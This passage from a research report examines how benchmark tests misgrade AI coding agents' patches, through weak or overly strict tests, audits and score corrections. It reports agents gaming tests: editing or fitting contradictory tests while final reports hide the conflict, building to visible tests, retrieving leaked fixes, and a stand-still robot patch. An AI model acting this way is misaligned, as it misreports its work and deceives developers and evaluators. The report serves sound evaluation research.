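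| Fails | Passes | The patch removed a symptom of the bug | 1,007 (39.5%) |
| Fails | Fails | The patch changed something, but the check would reject the developers' fix | 370 (14.5%) |
| Passes | Passes | Some old behaviour still works | 1,141 (44.8%) |
| Passes | Fails | The patch kept behaviour that the developers changed | 30 (1.2%) |

The checks in the last two rows, 46% of the total, provide no evidence that the bug is gone. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch after passing only such checks.

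Xu and Wu then told the agent, each time a check passed, whether that check also passed on the original code. This cut the share of runs without a relevant check to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% for a general reminder to consider what the check covers. The resolve rate was nearly the same, at 66.8% with the feedback and 66.0% with the reminder. The agent had better grounds for submitting its patches, but there was no clear sign that the patches themselves improved.

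The agent's working procedure also mattered. On a subset of 20 tasks, a harness that required a plan and a separate verification stage reduced the share of runs without a relevant check from 18.9% to 8.3%. With a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, 40.5% of runs on those tasks lacked a relevant check under the ordinary harness.

### Building the part that the tests can see

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table for web pages and asked them to rebuild it as a reusable library in another programming framework. The grading suite's 222 tests clicked and typed in a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In some runs the agent could start the tests and see each one's name and result, but not the test code.

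Six runs without access to the tests produced real but unfinished libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests. Of 12 runs with access, 11 passed 221 or 222. In the other run, the agent never ran the suite, and its library passed 161.

The runs with near-perfect scores produced very different products. In seven of the 12 runs with access, the demonstration page did some of the library's main work itself, such as sorting rows or resizing columns. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after they disabled the library's resizing code. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a Claude Opus 4.7 run whose page used the library. Another GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests even though its output contained no library.

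A correct library would have passed all the tests, but they didn't check whether another program could reuse the code, which the request explicitly required. Access to the tests also helped, as four of the six Claude runs with access passed every test with a page that used the library throughout, and no run without access did. This was one task with two agents, and the agents were building something new rather than repairing a bug, so it can't show how common the problem is in repair work.

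### When passing means breaking the specification

If a test contradicts the instructions, an agent that follows the instructions has to fail it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* on this idea. They took tasks from SWE-bench and a set of programming-contest problems, and had a language model alter the tests by either changing one expected result to a wrong one or adding a test that contradicted an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered test suite that the reference patch or an empty patch passed.

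The agent could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. It was told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. No code that followed the specification could pass the tests, so a pass meant that the agent had broken its instructions, either by changing the tests or by writing code to fit them. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one wrong expected result.

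Zhong and colleagues found that these rates depended heavily on the setup:

- **Wording.** On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. For o3, an older OpenAI model, the strictest wording still left 33%.
- **Access.** Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits to them but not code written to suit them.
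- **Feedback.** Allowing several submissions raised the average score on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.
- **A way out.** When the agent could end the run by asking for a person, GPT-5's rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tried newer models on 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Each model made 120 attempts:

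| Model | Attempts that cheated | Of those, reports that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 |

It's debatable whether all of this counts as cheating. The agents were told to implement the specification, but also that the team would accept the work when all the tests passed. An agent could reasonably conclude that the tests had priority. Ozer and Nti later added instructions to give the specification priority, leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 further attempts.

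But ambiguity doesn't explain the poor reporting, because the agent's reasoning identified the conflict in 97% of the attempts that cheated. Only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly. Kimi K3's reports usually made clear that a test was wrong, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's never did. A harness that records only passes and failures gives both models the same result.

Clear instructions don't always stop a model from cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary that cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems. It still cheated on 20% when the prompt told it not to.

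The available figures for the newest models cover agent work in general, not only coding tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The news site InternetUA (2026) reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### How a false pass becomes a training example

Training on repair tasks uses much the same harness as a benchmark:

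1. The model attempts a large number of tasks, often several times each.
2. The harness runs each task's tests on the patch and records a pass or a fail.
3. Developers train the model on the results. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they keep the runs that passed and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, they make the actions in passing runs more likely and those in failing runs less likely.

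Unless someone rechecks the patches before step 3, a wrong patch that passed counts as much as a correct one. Reinforcement learning can also favour the wrong method. Suppose real attempts to fix a hard bug pass 30% of the time, and a shortcut that satisfies the tests passes 90% of the time. The shortcut then earns a reward three times as often. Le and colleagues add that when a correct fix fails for technical reasons, the model learns to avoid good work.

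Rajan (2026), *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (third version), measures how often training tasks accept wrong patches. It calls a task "hackable" if an attacker can find a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference patch. The attacker was a language model told to write such patches, and it could see the tests and the start of the reference patch.

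Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch of this kind for 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. These rates are generous, because different behaviour isn't always wrong. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue mentions lowers them to 8.2% and 21.8%.

Those rates describe what the tests would let through, not what models normally submit. Rajan therefore also examined patches from three public sets of training runs, all of which had passed their tests:

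| Training runs | Patches compared with the reference | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 9 (2.3%) |

One wrong patch in the SWE-smith data stopped a service that issues login tokens from checking for an encrypted connection. Another, in R2E-Gym, sent a cookie to every subdomain of a site despite a setting meant to prevent that. SWE-smith's developers had trained a repair model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, on the dataset's runs.

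The percentages are lower than the 11–20% from re-gradings of SWE-bench, at least partly because Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it misbehaved on a case that the issue described. Language models made all the final judgements, and they didn't fully agree. For SWE-smith, the range is 6.4% to 10.5% after a second model's review.

It's less clear how much damage such examples do. Rajan did not train a model to find out, but cites an experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed the score on held-out tests by only 0.20 percentage points. Rajan also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that models that learned to exploit tests during training went on to misbehave in other ways.

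### Repairing weak tests with a language model

A test added to reject a wrong patch can also reject the correct one. Language models can write such tests with little effort, and Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 do this for some of the weak SWE-bench tasks. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Some imported code from a path that didn't exist, and others required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Training an agent with a test like this as the reward would penalise the correct fix.

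Using another model to check the tests did not solve the problem. In one trial, a model acting as judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one of the seven repairs worked. The June version of the audit had relied on the judge and reported nine of 11 tasks repaired.

Rajan now accepts a new test only if the reference patch passes it and the wrong patch fails it when the harness runs the test. A later, larger search of SWE-smith's data found 324 wrong patches and produced tests that met this standard for 290 of them. Each of these tests catches a known mistake, but a future model might make a different one.

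### Passes that come from knowing the answer

An agent may also pass because it found the developers' fix. Le and colleagues describe two leaks besides the run that copied a fix from the project's history. In one, an agent with web access was repairing xz, a compression package for Go. Its first four actions fetched web pages, and the last of those pages was the developers' fix. In the other, the agent could read a folder meant for the grader, and its patch for a crash in PHP's debugger was identical to the developers' patch.

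The patches in the history and web cases passed both the PoC and the developers' tests. Turning off an agent's search tool isn't enough to prevent web leaks, because an agent with a command line can often still reach the internet. None of the 13 benchmarks and datasets in Le and colleagues' survey blocks network access.

Gui (2026) reports in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every model tested on hard problems searched its environment for the finished fix, even though the fix wasn't there. Gui attributes this to training in environments that leaked answers.

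A model can also remember a fix from its training data. Shen and colleagues looked for signs of this in SEC-bench, whose vulnerabilities and fixes are public. They needed a measure that would recognise the same fix with a different comment or error message, so they adapted CodeBLEU, the similarity score for code, into one called *DiffBLEU*:

DiffBLEU = 0.3*B* + 0.3*K* + 0.2*S* + 0.2*D*

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. *B* measures how many short sequences of code the two patches share, and *K* does the same with extra weight on the programming language's keywords. *S* compares the structure of the code around the changes, and *D* compares how data moves through it. The method ignores comments and the wording of messages, and keeps added lines separate from deleted ones.

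A patch that scores above 0.75 counts as a likely copy. For example, a patch with 0.8 for *B* and *K* and 0.7 for *S* and *D* scores 0.76. A manual check found no false alarms above this threshold, but 1.1% of the patches below it were copies that it had missed.

Shen and colleagues compared each model working alone, with only the code that the developers had changed, and as an agent with the whole repository:

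| Model | Likely copies, model alone | Likely copies, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

Agents average about 25%, compared with 11% for the models alone. Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing more of the code helps a model recall the fix.

Other explanations are possible. An agent can investigate the bug and test its work, which should bring more of its patches close to the developers' version even if it has no memory of that version. If a missing length check has one natural place and form, two competent programmers will write nearly the same line. SEC-bench also leaves each project's history in the repository, so an agent with access to that history could have looked up the fix.

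Rajan's audit shows how hard it is to separate these causes. When the attacker was told to write wrong patches and could not see the reference patch, 28 of its 91 passing patches still matched the reference apart from trivial differences. Rajan notes that the model may have remembered those fixes or may simply have found the shortest patch that passed. The 25% is therefore better read as the share of patches that may be copies.

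## When do tests reject a good fix?

A test can also fail a patch that fixes the bug. Developers usually write tests to confirm their own fix, so the tests may depend on details that nobody gave the agent. Audits in 2026 found such tests in roughly a fifth to a third of the tasks in two leading repair benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

### What a correct patch can fail on

Some tests require the fix to define a function with a particular name. Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, ignored the types that programmers write beside a function's arguments, and a user asked for the diagrams to include them. The developers' fix happened to add a helper function called `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that an agent that solves the problem without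 a function of that name fails as soon as the test file loads.

Some tests require a particular value that the issue doesn't specify. Django's date-selection widget crashed if a request contained an enormous year, and the issue asked only for the crash to stop. The test accepts only the text `0-0-0` as the result. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that a fix could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as the widget already does for other invalid dates.

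A test can also depend on how a fix is implemented. In another Django task, a login form had lost the length limit on its username field. The test checks that the program stores the limit as the number 255. Patches that store it as the text `'255'` fail, even though they produce the same web page.

Some tests check behaviour unrelated to the issue. One change to SymPy fixed three bugs in `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The SWE-bench task describes only one of the bugs, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

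Occasionally the test and the task contradict each other. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a SWE-Bench Pro task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary in which the description specifies one space and the hidden test requires two. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Flipt's developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The benchmark kept the tests from that version, so a correct program fails them.

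Finally, a good fix can fail because of the environment the tests run in. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for Teleport, a tool that controls access to servers. The test needed a program called SoftHSM, which the test machine didn't have, so it never ran and the harness counted it as failed. Scale AI also had to remove outdated tests from *SWE-Bench Pro*, including some that required the year to be 2025. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, uses only the 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own systems.

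### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to remove tasks whose tests reject good fixes. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they found.

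| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: the tests enforce details of one implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Too wide: the tests check functions that the task doesn't describe | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The `get_annotation` test is too narrow, and the `nthroot_mod` tests are too wide.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, and tests that reject good fixes are one cause of such failures. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is best read as a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

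Even if only those 82 tasks had tests that rejected every fix that differed from the developers' own, an agent that fixed all 500 bugs in its own way would score 83.6%. That is only 2.7 points above the best published score at the time, 80.9%.

OpenAI also abandoned the benchmark because of contamination. The frontier models it tested could reproduce some tasks or fixes from their training data, including the details that a narrow test requires. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

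### SWE-Bench Pro and its developers' reply

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which generally need longer changes than those in SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks include a list of requirements meant to tell the agent about details the tests check. *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper introducing the benchmark, reports that a professional engineer reviewed every problem and removed ambiguous tests.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how it checked the tasks:

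1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.
2. AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
3. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarises the two reviews as finding about 30% of tasks broken. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks in the first review and 9.4% in the second, which was done by engineers. The other categories were overly strict tests, instructions that omitted a requirement and misleading instructions, all of which can make a good fix fail. If each broken task counts once, these three categories cover about 23% of the benchmark in the first review and 25% in the second. The reviews therefore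 nearly agree on how many tasks can reject a good fix, and differ mainly on how many have weak tests.

The true share of overly lenient tests may be higher than either figure. OpenAI's filter relied partly on failed attempts, which can reveal an overly strict test but not a lenient one. In the LessWrong audit, Claude examined 100 randomly chosen tasks, and the most common problem it found was overly lenient tests.

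OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. Its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in an index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. But SWE-Bench Pro's own developers later found many of the same faults.

In October, Dan and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, published a revised version after 23 engineers had spent 404 hours on it. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks:

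| Main defect | Tasks | Share of the benchmark | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something unstated or contradict the instructions | 156 | 21% | Good fixes fail |
| The grading software or environment is faulty | 247 | 34% | Good fixes fail |
| The tests are too weak | 34 | 5% | Incomplete fixes pass |
| The instructions give away the solution | 22 | 3% | The task is too easy |
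| Other | 21 | 3% | – |

The first and third rows are close to OpenAI's figures. Many of the changes were small, so the total of 66% doesn't mean that two-thirds of grades were wrong. For 223 tasks, the developers changed only grading files, for example to run fewer unrelated tests.

When strict tests required a detail missing from the instructions, Dan and colleagues added the detail rather than loosen the tests. If the fault lay in the tests, they discarded the task. To check a new instruction, they gave it to a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch. They kept the change only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

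One repaired task concerns Vuls, a vulnerability scanner that had to list the applications on a Mac. When the scanner couldn't read an application's name, the agents' code reported `Sample.app`, as the instructions implied, but the test expected `Sample`. None of the agents tried on the original version solved it. Once the instructions specified that `.app` should be dropped, all five systems in the comparison solved the task.

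Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. The best score OpenAI reported for the original benchmark was 80.3%. The two figures come from different sets of tasks and possibly different models, so the gap doesn't measure how many good fixes the old tests rejected.

### Security tests tied to one fix

PatchEval, the security benchmark with runnable tests for 230 vulnerabilities, had a similar problem. It adapted some of its proof-of-concept tests from the projects' regression tests. The adapted tests depended too closely on how a particular patch worked, so another patch could close the vulnerability and still fail.

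In July 2026 they released PatchEval-Verified, with revised tests that check whether the vulnerability is still exploitable. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), the project's page, lists these scores among others:

| Version | Agent | Vulnerabilities repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Original, November 2025 | Best of those tested | 53 of 230 (23.0%) |
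| Verified | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol (highest) | 193 of 230 (83.9%) |
| Verified | OpenCode, Qwen3.7 Plus (lowest) | 144 of 230 (62.6%) |

The original score comes from Wei and colleagues. The new results all come from more recent models, so the increase reflects both better models and fairer tests. Separating the two effects would require running the new tests on the old patches.

The revision also made some tests stricter. The project warns that the original fix for a vulnerability may fail the strengthened PoC. That could mean the fix was incomplete, as PyYAML's was, or that the new test is wrong. Benchmarks normally guard against wrong tests by requiring the reference patch to pass, but they lack that safeguard wherever the reference patch fails.

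### When the agent's own test gets in the way

In the Fiber case, a correct patch failed because the agent's edits to the test file collided with the developers' edits. Le and colleagues found that both had imported the package `net` and rewritten the test `Test_Ctx_IsFromLocal`.

The harness stored the developers' test as a patch, which Git can apply only if the lines it changes still match the original. Those lines had changed, so Git rejected the whole patch and the developers' test never ran.

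An agent that submitted the same fix without a test of its own would have passed. This kind of error therefore penalises agents for good practice, and how often it occurs depends on their habits rather than on chance.

SWE-Bench Pro's original harness had the same fault. One Flipt task requires changing a setting, so a correct patch also updates a sample configuration file. The hidden tests edit that file too, and the harness couldn't apply them over the agent's version. Conflicts like this caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail. After Dan and colleagues changed the harness to restore the files before adding the tests, no runs failed this way.

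A harness can also stop an agent from finishing. Claude Code used a second model to check whether each shell command was safe before running it, but Le and colleagues' harness had no connection to that model, so every command was delayed by about two minutes. On a large project, such delays can use up the time limit, and the agent then appears unable to fix the bug.

### Loosening the tests and grading again

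Aggarwal and Hu used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge, from each task's description and tests, whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail. They flagged a task only if both models answered yes, which happened for 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro.

On tasks that people had already assessed, the method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those without. The 4% comes only from SWE-bench Verified, so the figure for SWE-Bench Pro is less certain.

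The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The gap was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty, so hard tasks alone don't explain it.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the flagged tests. A loosened test still had to fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch. They reran 2,186 patches that had failed the fail-to-pass tests but broken nothing else, and 61% now passed.

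In one task, users asked for Pylint, which checks Python code for mistakes, to stop storing data in its existing folder and follow a standard that uses `~/.local/share`. The original test required a cache folder. All 30 submissions failed that test but passed a loosened version of it.

Loosening a test also lets more wrong patches pass. As a control, Claude loosened tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of these newly passing patches came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read a sample of them and found that in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% therefore probably includes some wrong patches, and Aggarwal and Hu treat the resulting gains in score as upper limits.

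### Errors that cancel in the average

An agent's score combines both kinds of error:

score = correct fixes − correct fixes rejected + wrong patches accepted

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. Agent A is better at repair, but it often chooses a different design from the developers'. Agent B's patches are more superficial, but weak tests accept them.

| | Correct fixes | Correct fixes rejected | Wrong patches accepted | Score |
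|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70 | 10 | 2 | 62 |
| Agent B | 60 | 2 | 10 | 68 |
| Average | 65 | 6 | 6 | 65 |

The average score is exactly right, but the worse agent scores six points higher than the better one. Someone who checked only whether the benchmark was too harsh or too lenient overall would miss this error.

If the tests made errors at the same rates for both agents, the better agent would still score higher, but by a smaller margin. Suppose agent A correctly fixes 70% of bugs and agent B 60%, and the tests reject 10% of each agent's correct fixes and accept 20% of its wrong patches. Agent A then scores 63 + 6 = 69 and agent B scores 54 + 8 = 62, so the gap shrinks from ten points to seven.

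The real submissions didn't all benefit equally from looser tests. If every newly passing patch counted, each of the top 30 would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank:

| Submission | Resolved originally | Newly passing | New total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, Claude Opus 4.5 | 396 | 41 | 437 | 1 → 3 |
| TRAE, Doubao Seed Code | 394 | 45 | 439 | 3 → 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 384 | 54 | 438 | 6 → 2 |
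| JoyCode | 373 | 33 | 406 | 14 → 24 |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.2 | 359 | 60 | 419 | 23 → 14 |

These new ranks aren't necessarily more accurate, because they correct for strict tests but not weak ones. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the weak tests with SWE-ABS, the leading agent fell to fifth. That agent is probably the same submission as TRAE in this table, since both had 394 passes. TRAE ranks first here when the strict tests are loosened.

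## What would a more trustworthy repair score consist of?

A more trustworthy score would come with two error rates, the share of passing patches that are wrong and the share of failing patches that are good. Researchers can estimate both by reviewing samples of patches. They can also test the grading software by submitting patches whose quality they already know.

### Correcting a pass rate

Let *p* be the pass rate, *d* the false discovery rate and *r* the share of rejected patches that were in fact good. Then

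correct share = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and 90% of its patches pass the tests (*p* = 0.90). Of the passing patches, 33% are wrong (*d* = 0.33), and of the failing patches, 5% are correct (*r* = 0.05). The 90 passing patches then include 60.3 correct ones, and the 10 failing patches include 0.5. The corrected score is 60.8%, compared with a raw pass rate of 90%.

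The first two values are close to those for Claude Opus 4.7 in the study by Le and colleagues, if a wrong patch is defined as one that fails the developers' tests. A PoC seldom rejects a patch that those tests would accept; this happened in one of 734 results across the study's controlled experiments.

When most patches pass, *d* affects the corrected score much more than *r* does. In the example, raising *d* by ten percentage points lowers the corrected score by nine points, while raising *r* by ten points adds one. With strict tests and a lower pass rate, the corrected score can be higher than the uncorrected one. If *p* = 0.60, *d* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.30, the correct share is 0.54 + 0.12 = 66%, compared with an uncorrected score of 60%.

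To estimate *d*, reviewers can check a random sample of the passing patches. If they read 50 and find 10 wrong, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 33%. For the agent that passed 90% of its tasks, the corrected score could then be from 61% to 80%. Reading 200 patches and finding 40 wrong would narrow that range to 67–77%.

The sample has to be random, unlike the 77 patches Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected, which all behaved differently from the reference. Reviewers can't settle every case, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends keeping a separate category for uncertain judgements. If ten of the 50 patches are wrong and five are uncertain, *d* in the sample is between 20% and 30%.

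### Why each agent needs its own estimate

Two agents can have different false discovery rates even if the check treats them identically. Suppose it accepts 95% of good patches and 20% of bad ones:

| | Good patches | Bad patches | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 20 | 76 | 4 | 5% |
| Agent B | 40 | 60 | 38 | 12 | 24% |

A check can be more accurate for some agents than for others, because agents make different mistakes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured this for language models used as judges. Three models read patches from 35 versions of a simple agent on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks and decided whether each patch resolved the issue. Li compared their verdicts with the test results. The judges accepted between 2% and 95% of the patches that failed the tests, depending on the judge and the agent. This share tended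 to be higher for stronger agents, whose failed patches may look more convincing.

A common shortcut is to measure a judge's errors on one agent and use them to correct the scores of the next. If the judge accepts a share *t* of good patches and *f* of bad ones, and accepts a share *q* of all the new agent's patches, then

estimated correct share = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

With *t* = 0.90, *f* = 0.60 and *q* = 0.80, the estimate is 67%. If *f* is really 0.66 for the new agent, the estimate should be 58%. The estimate is sensitive to *f* because the formula divides by *t* − *f*, which is small.

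Li tried this on 20 pairs of older and newer agents. Without any correction, the judges misstated the difference between the two agents by 3.8 percentage points on average. Correcting with the older agent's error rates raised that to 19.5 points. The size of the increase depends on the judge. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through, but on the part it completed, its error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

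A test's error rate can also differ between agents. In PatchBench, 36% to 56% of the patches that passed the PoC check were wrong, depending on the agent, so applying a single correction to all agents would have favoured those with the highest share of wrong passes.

### A benchmark where 94% of passing patches were correct

Tests can be much more reliable than the C and C++ studies suggest. *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 vulnerabilities from 60 Python projects. Each comes with an exploit test, taken from the developers' fix, and the project's own functional tests. The researchers tried three agents, two models without tools, and one specialised repair system. Two of the researchers then compared every passing patch with the developers' fix.

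| System | Passed the exploit test | Also passed the functional tests | Judged equivalent to the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 51 | 43 | 41 |
| Trae Agent | 33 | 30 | 29 |
| SWE-agent | 27 | 24 | 22 |
| Others | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 119 | 104 | 98 |

Of the patches that passed both the exploit test and the functional tests, 94% were judged correct. The other six handled the tested attack but left out conditions that the developers had covered. Another 15 patches passed the exploit test but failed the functional tests. If all 15 were wrong, then 21 of the 119 patches that passed the exploit test were wrong, a false discovery rate of 18%. The researchers suspect that some of the 15 were correct and failed because the tests were fragile.

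In PVBench, by contrast, 42% of the patches that passed the basic checks failed the developers' tests. The main reason for the gap is probably that Vul4Py's exploit test is itself a developers' test. Many of the patches that inflated PVBench's pass rate would not have been among Vul4Py's 119. It is fairer to compare Vul4Py with the PVBench patches that also passed the developers' tests. Reviewers judged about 90% of those correct. With only 104 patches, the difference between 90% and Vul4Py's 94% could easily be due to chance.

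Vul4Py also gave its agents more help by telling them which files and lines the developers had changed. This made them less likely to change a different function, as many of the failed patches in PVBench did.

The type of flaw may matter too. Vul4Py's most common flaws are missing limits on resource use and poor checking of input. A test for these can require the program to reject or clean the malicious input, not just avoid a crash. Programming language alone is a weaker explanation, because Go and Rust, like Python, prevent most memory errors, yet patches in those languages often failed the developers' tests in Le and colleagues' study.

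The projects' test suites may also be unusually good. Vul4Py includes only vulnerabilities whose fix came with a relevant test and whose project has functional tests that run reliably. Developers who write such tests probably test the rest of their code more carefully than average.

The 94% also depends on the judgment of reviewers who had helped build the benchmark. Before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement score (κ) was 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they overlooked five wrong patches among the 98, the true figure would be 89%.

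### Submitting patches with known answers

Benchmark developers normally check that the reference patch passes and the original program fails. A few more submissions would test the oracle much harder:

| Submission | Right verdict | Likely problem if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An empty patch | Fail | The tests don't detect the bug, or the harness isn't grading the agent's code |
| A patch that deletes the feature | Fail | No test uses the feature and checks its result |
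| Known bad patches | Fail | The tests accept that kind of mistake |
| Correct fixes written in different ways | Pass | The tests require details of one implementation |
| The reference patch, many times | Pass every time | The result depends on chance |

*RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) shows why the deletion test matters. The benchmark has 33 bugs in robot navigation software, and its harness compiles each patch and drives a robot in simulation. In an early version, 10 of 15 tasks checked only that the robot didn't collide with anything, and a robot that stands still never does. Tuzikov predicted that a patch that kept the robot still would pass, then submitted one, and it passed. A model given the task found the same trick unprompted. The benchmark now also checks that the robot can still do what it could before the patch.

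Tuzikov then wrote 11 bad patches that hid a failure without repairing it, and five correct fixes that differed from the reference. The benchmark accepted all 16. Testing only the five correct fixes would have made the oracle look perfect, because even an oracle that accepts every patch accepts the correct ones.

Part of the problem was the rule for combining the measurements. The original rule checked whether each run fell within a range based on the reference version. Statistically comparing all of a patch's runs with the reference runs caught four of the 11 bad patches and accepted all five good ones. A looser threshold caught seven but rejected one good patch.

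No rule could have caught some of the others, because the harness didn't record the data that would have shown the fault. One patch accepted a new setting, reported success and then ignored the setting, yet the robot moved the same way. To detect this, the harness would have to record which setting the program was actually using.

RoboBugBench can also reject correct patches by chance, since a patch must pass all three simulation runs. If a correct patch passes a single run 90% of the time, it passes all three only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time.

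### Planting defects in the grader

The grading software can also have bugs. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, tested the grader of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Chen wrote eight checks for it. One requires a run in which the agent does nothing to fail, and another requires the reference solution to pass.

To test these checks, Chen planted seven kinds of defect in three versions of the grader. One kind made the grader pass everything, and another made it ignore the final state of the database. The checks caught 54 of the 57 defective graders whose behaviour measurably differed from the original. The three they missed had the same defect, which hid an error inside the grader and so disabled the check meant to find it.

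The checks can also detect a real fault that Chen had come across earlier. To work out the right answer, τ-bench's grader resets the database, runs the reference solution and leaves the result in place. This causes no problems in τ-bench's own software, but Chen's harness graded each run a second time after it had ended, and so compared the reference solution's result with itself. An agent that said goodbye without changing anything could therefore pass the database check.

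Correcting this lowered the success rate across 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the top-scoring agent fell to third. A repair harness that accidentally left the reference patch in place would have the same problem, and an empty patch would expose it immediately by passing the tests.

A grader that catches every planted fault can still pass an incomplete fix. Luo and colleagues admitted a task to SecProbe only if its hidden grader gave the reference program full marks and caught every security fault they had planted to test the grader. An expert still judged eight of 100 passing patches to be incomplete.

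### Estimating what the tests missed

Planting known faults can also help estimate how many real ones got through. Engineers have used this method, called *fault seeding*, since the 1970s. In program repair, it could work like this:

1. Researchers write 50 wrong patches and run the grading tests on them. The tests catch 40, a detection rate of 80%.
2. An agent submits 100 patches. The tests reject 32 and pass 68.
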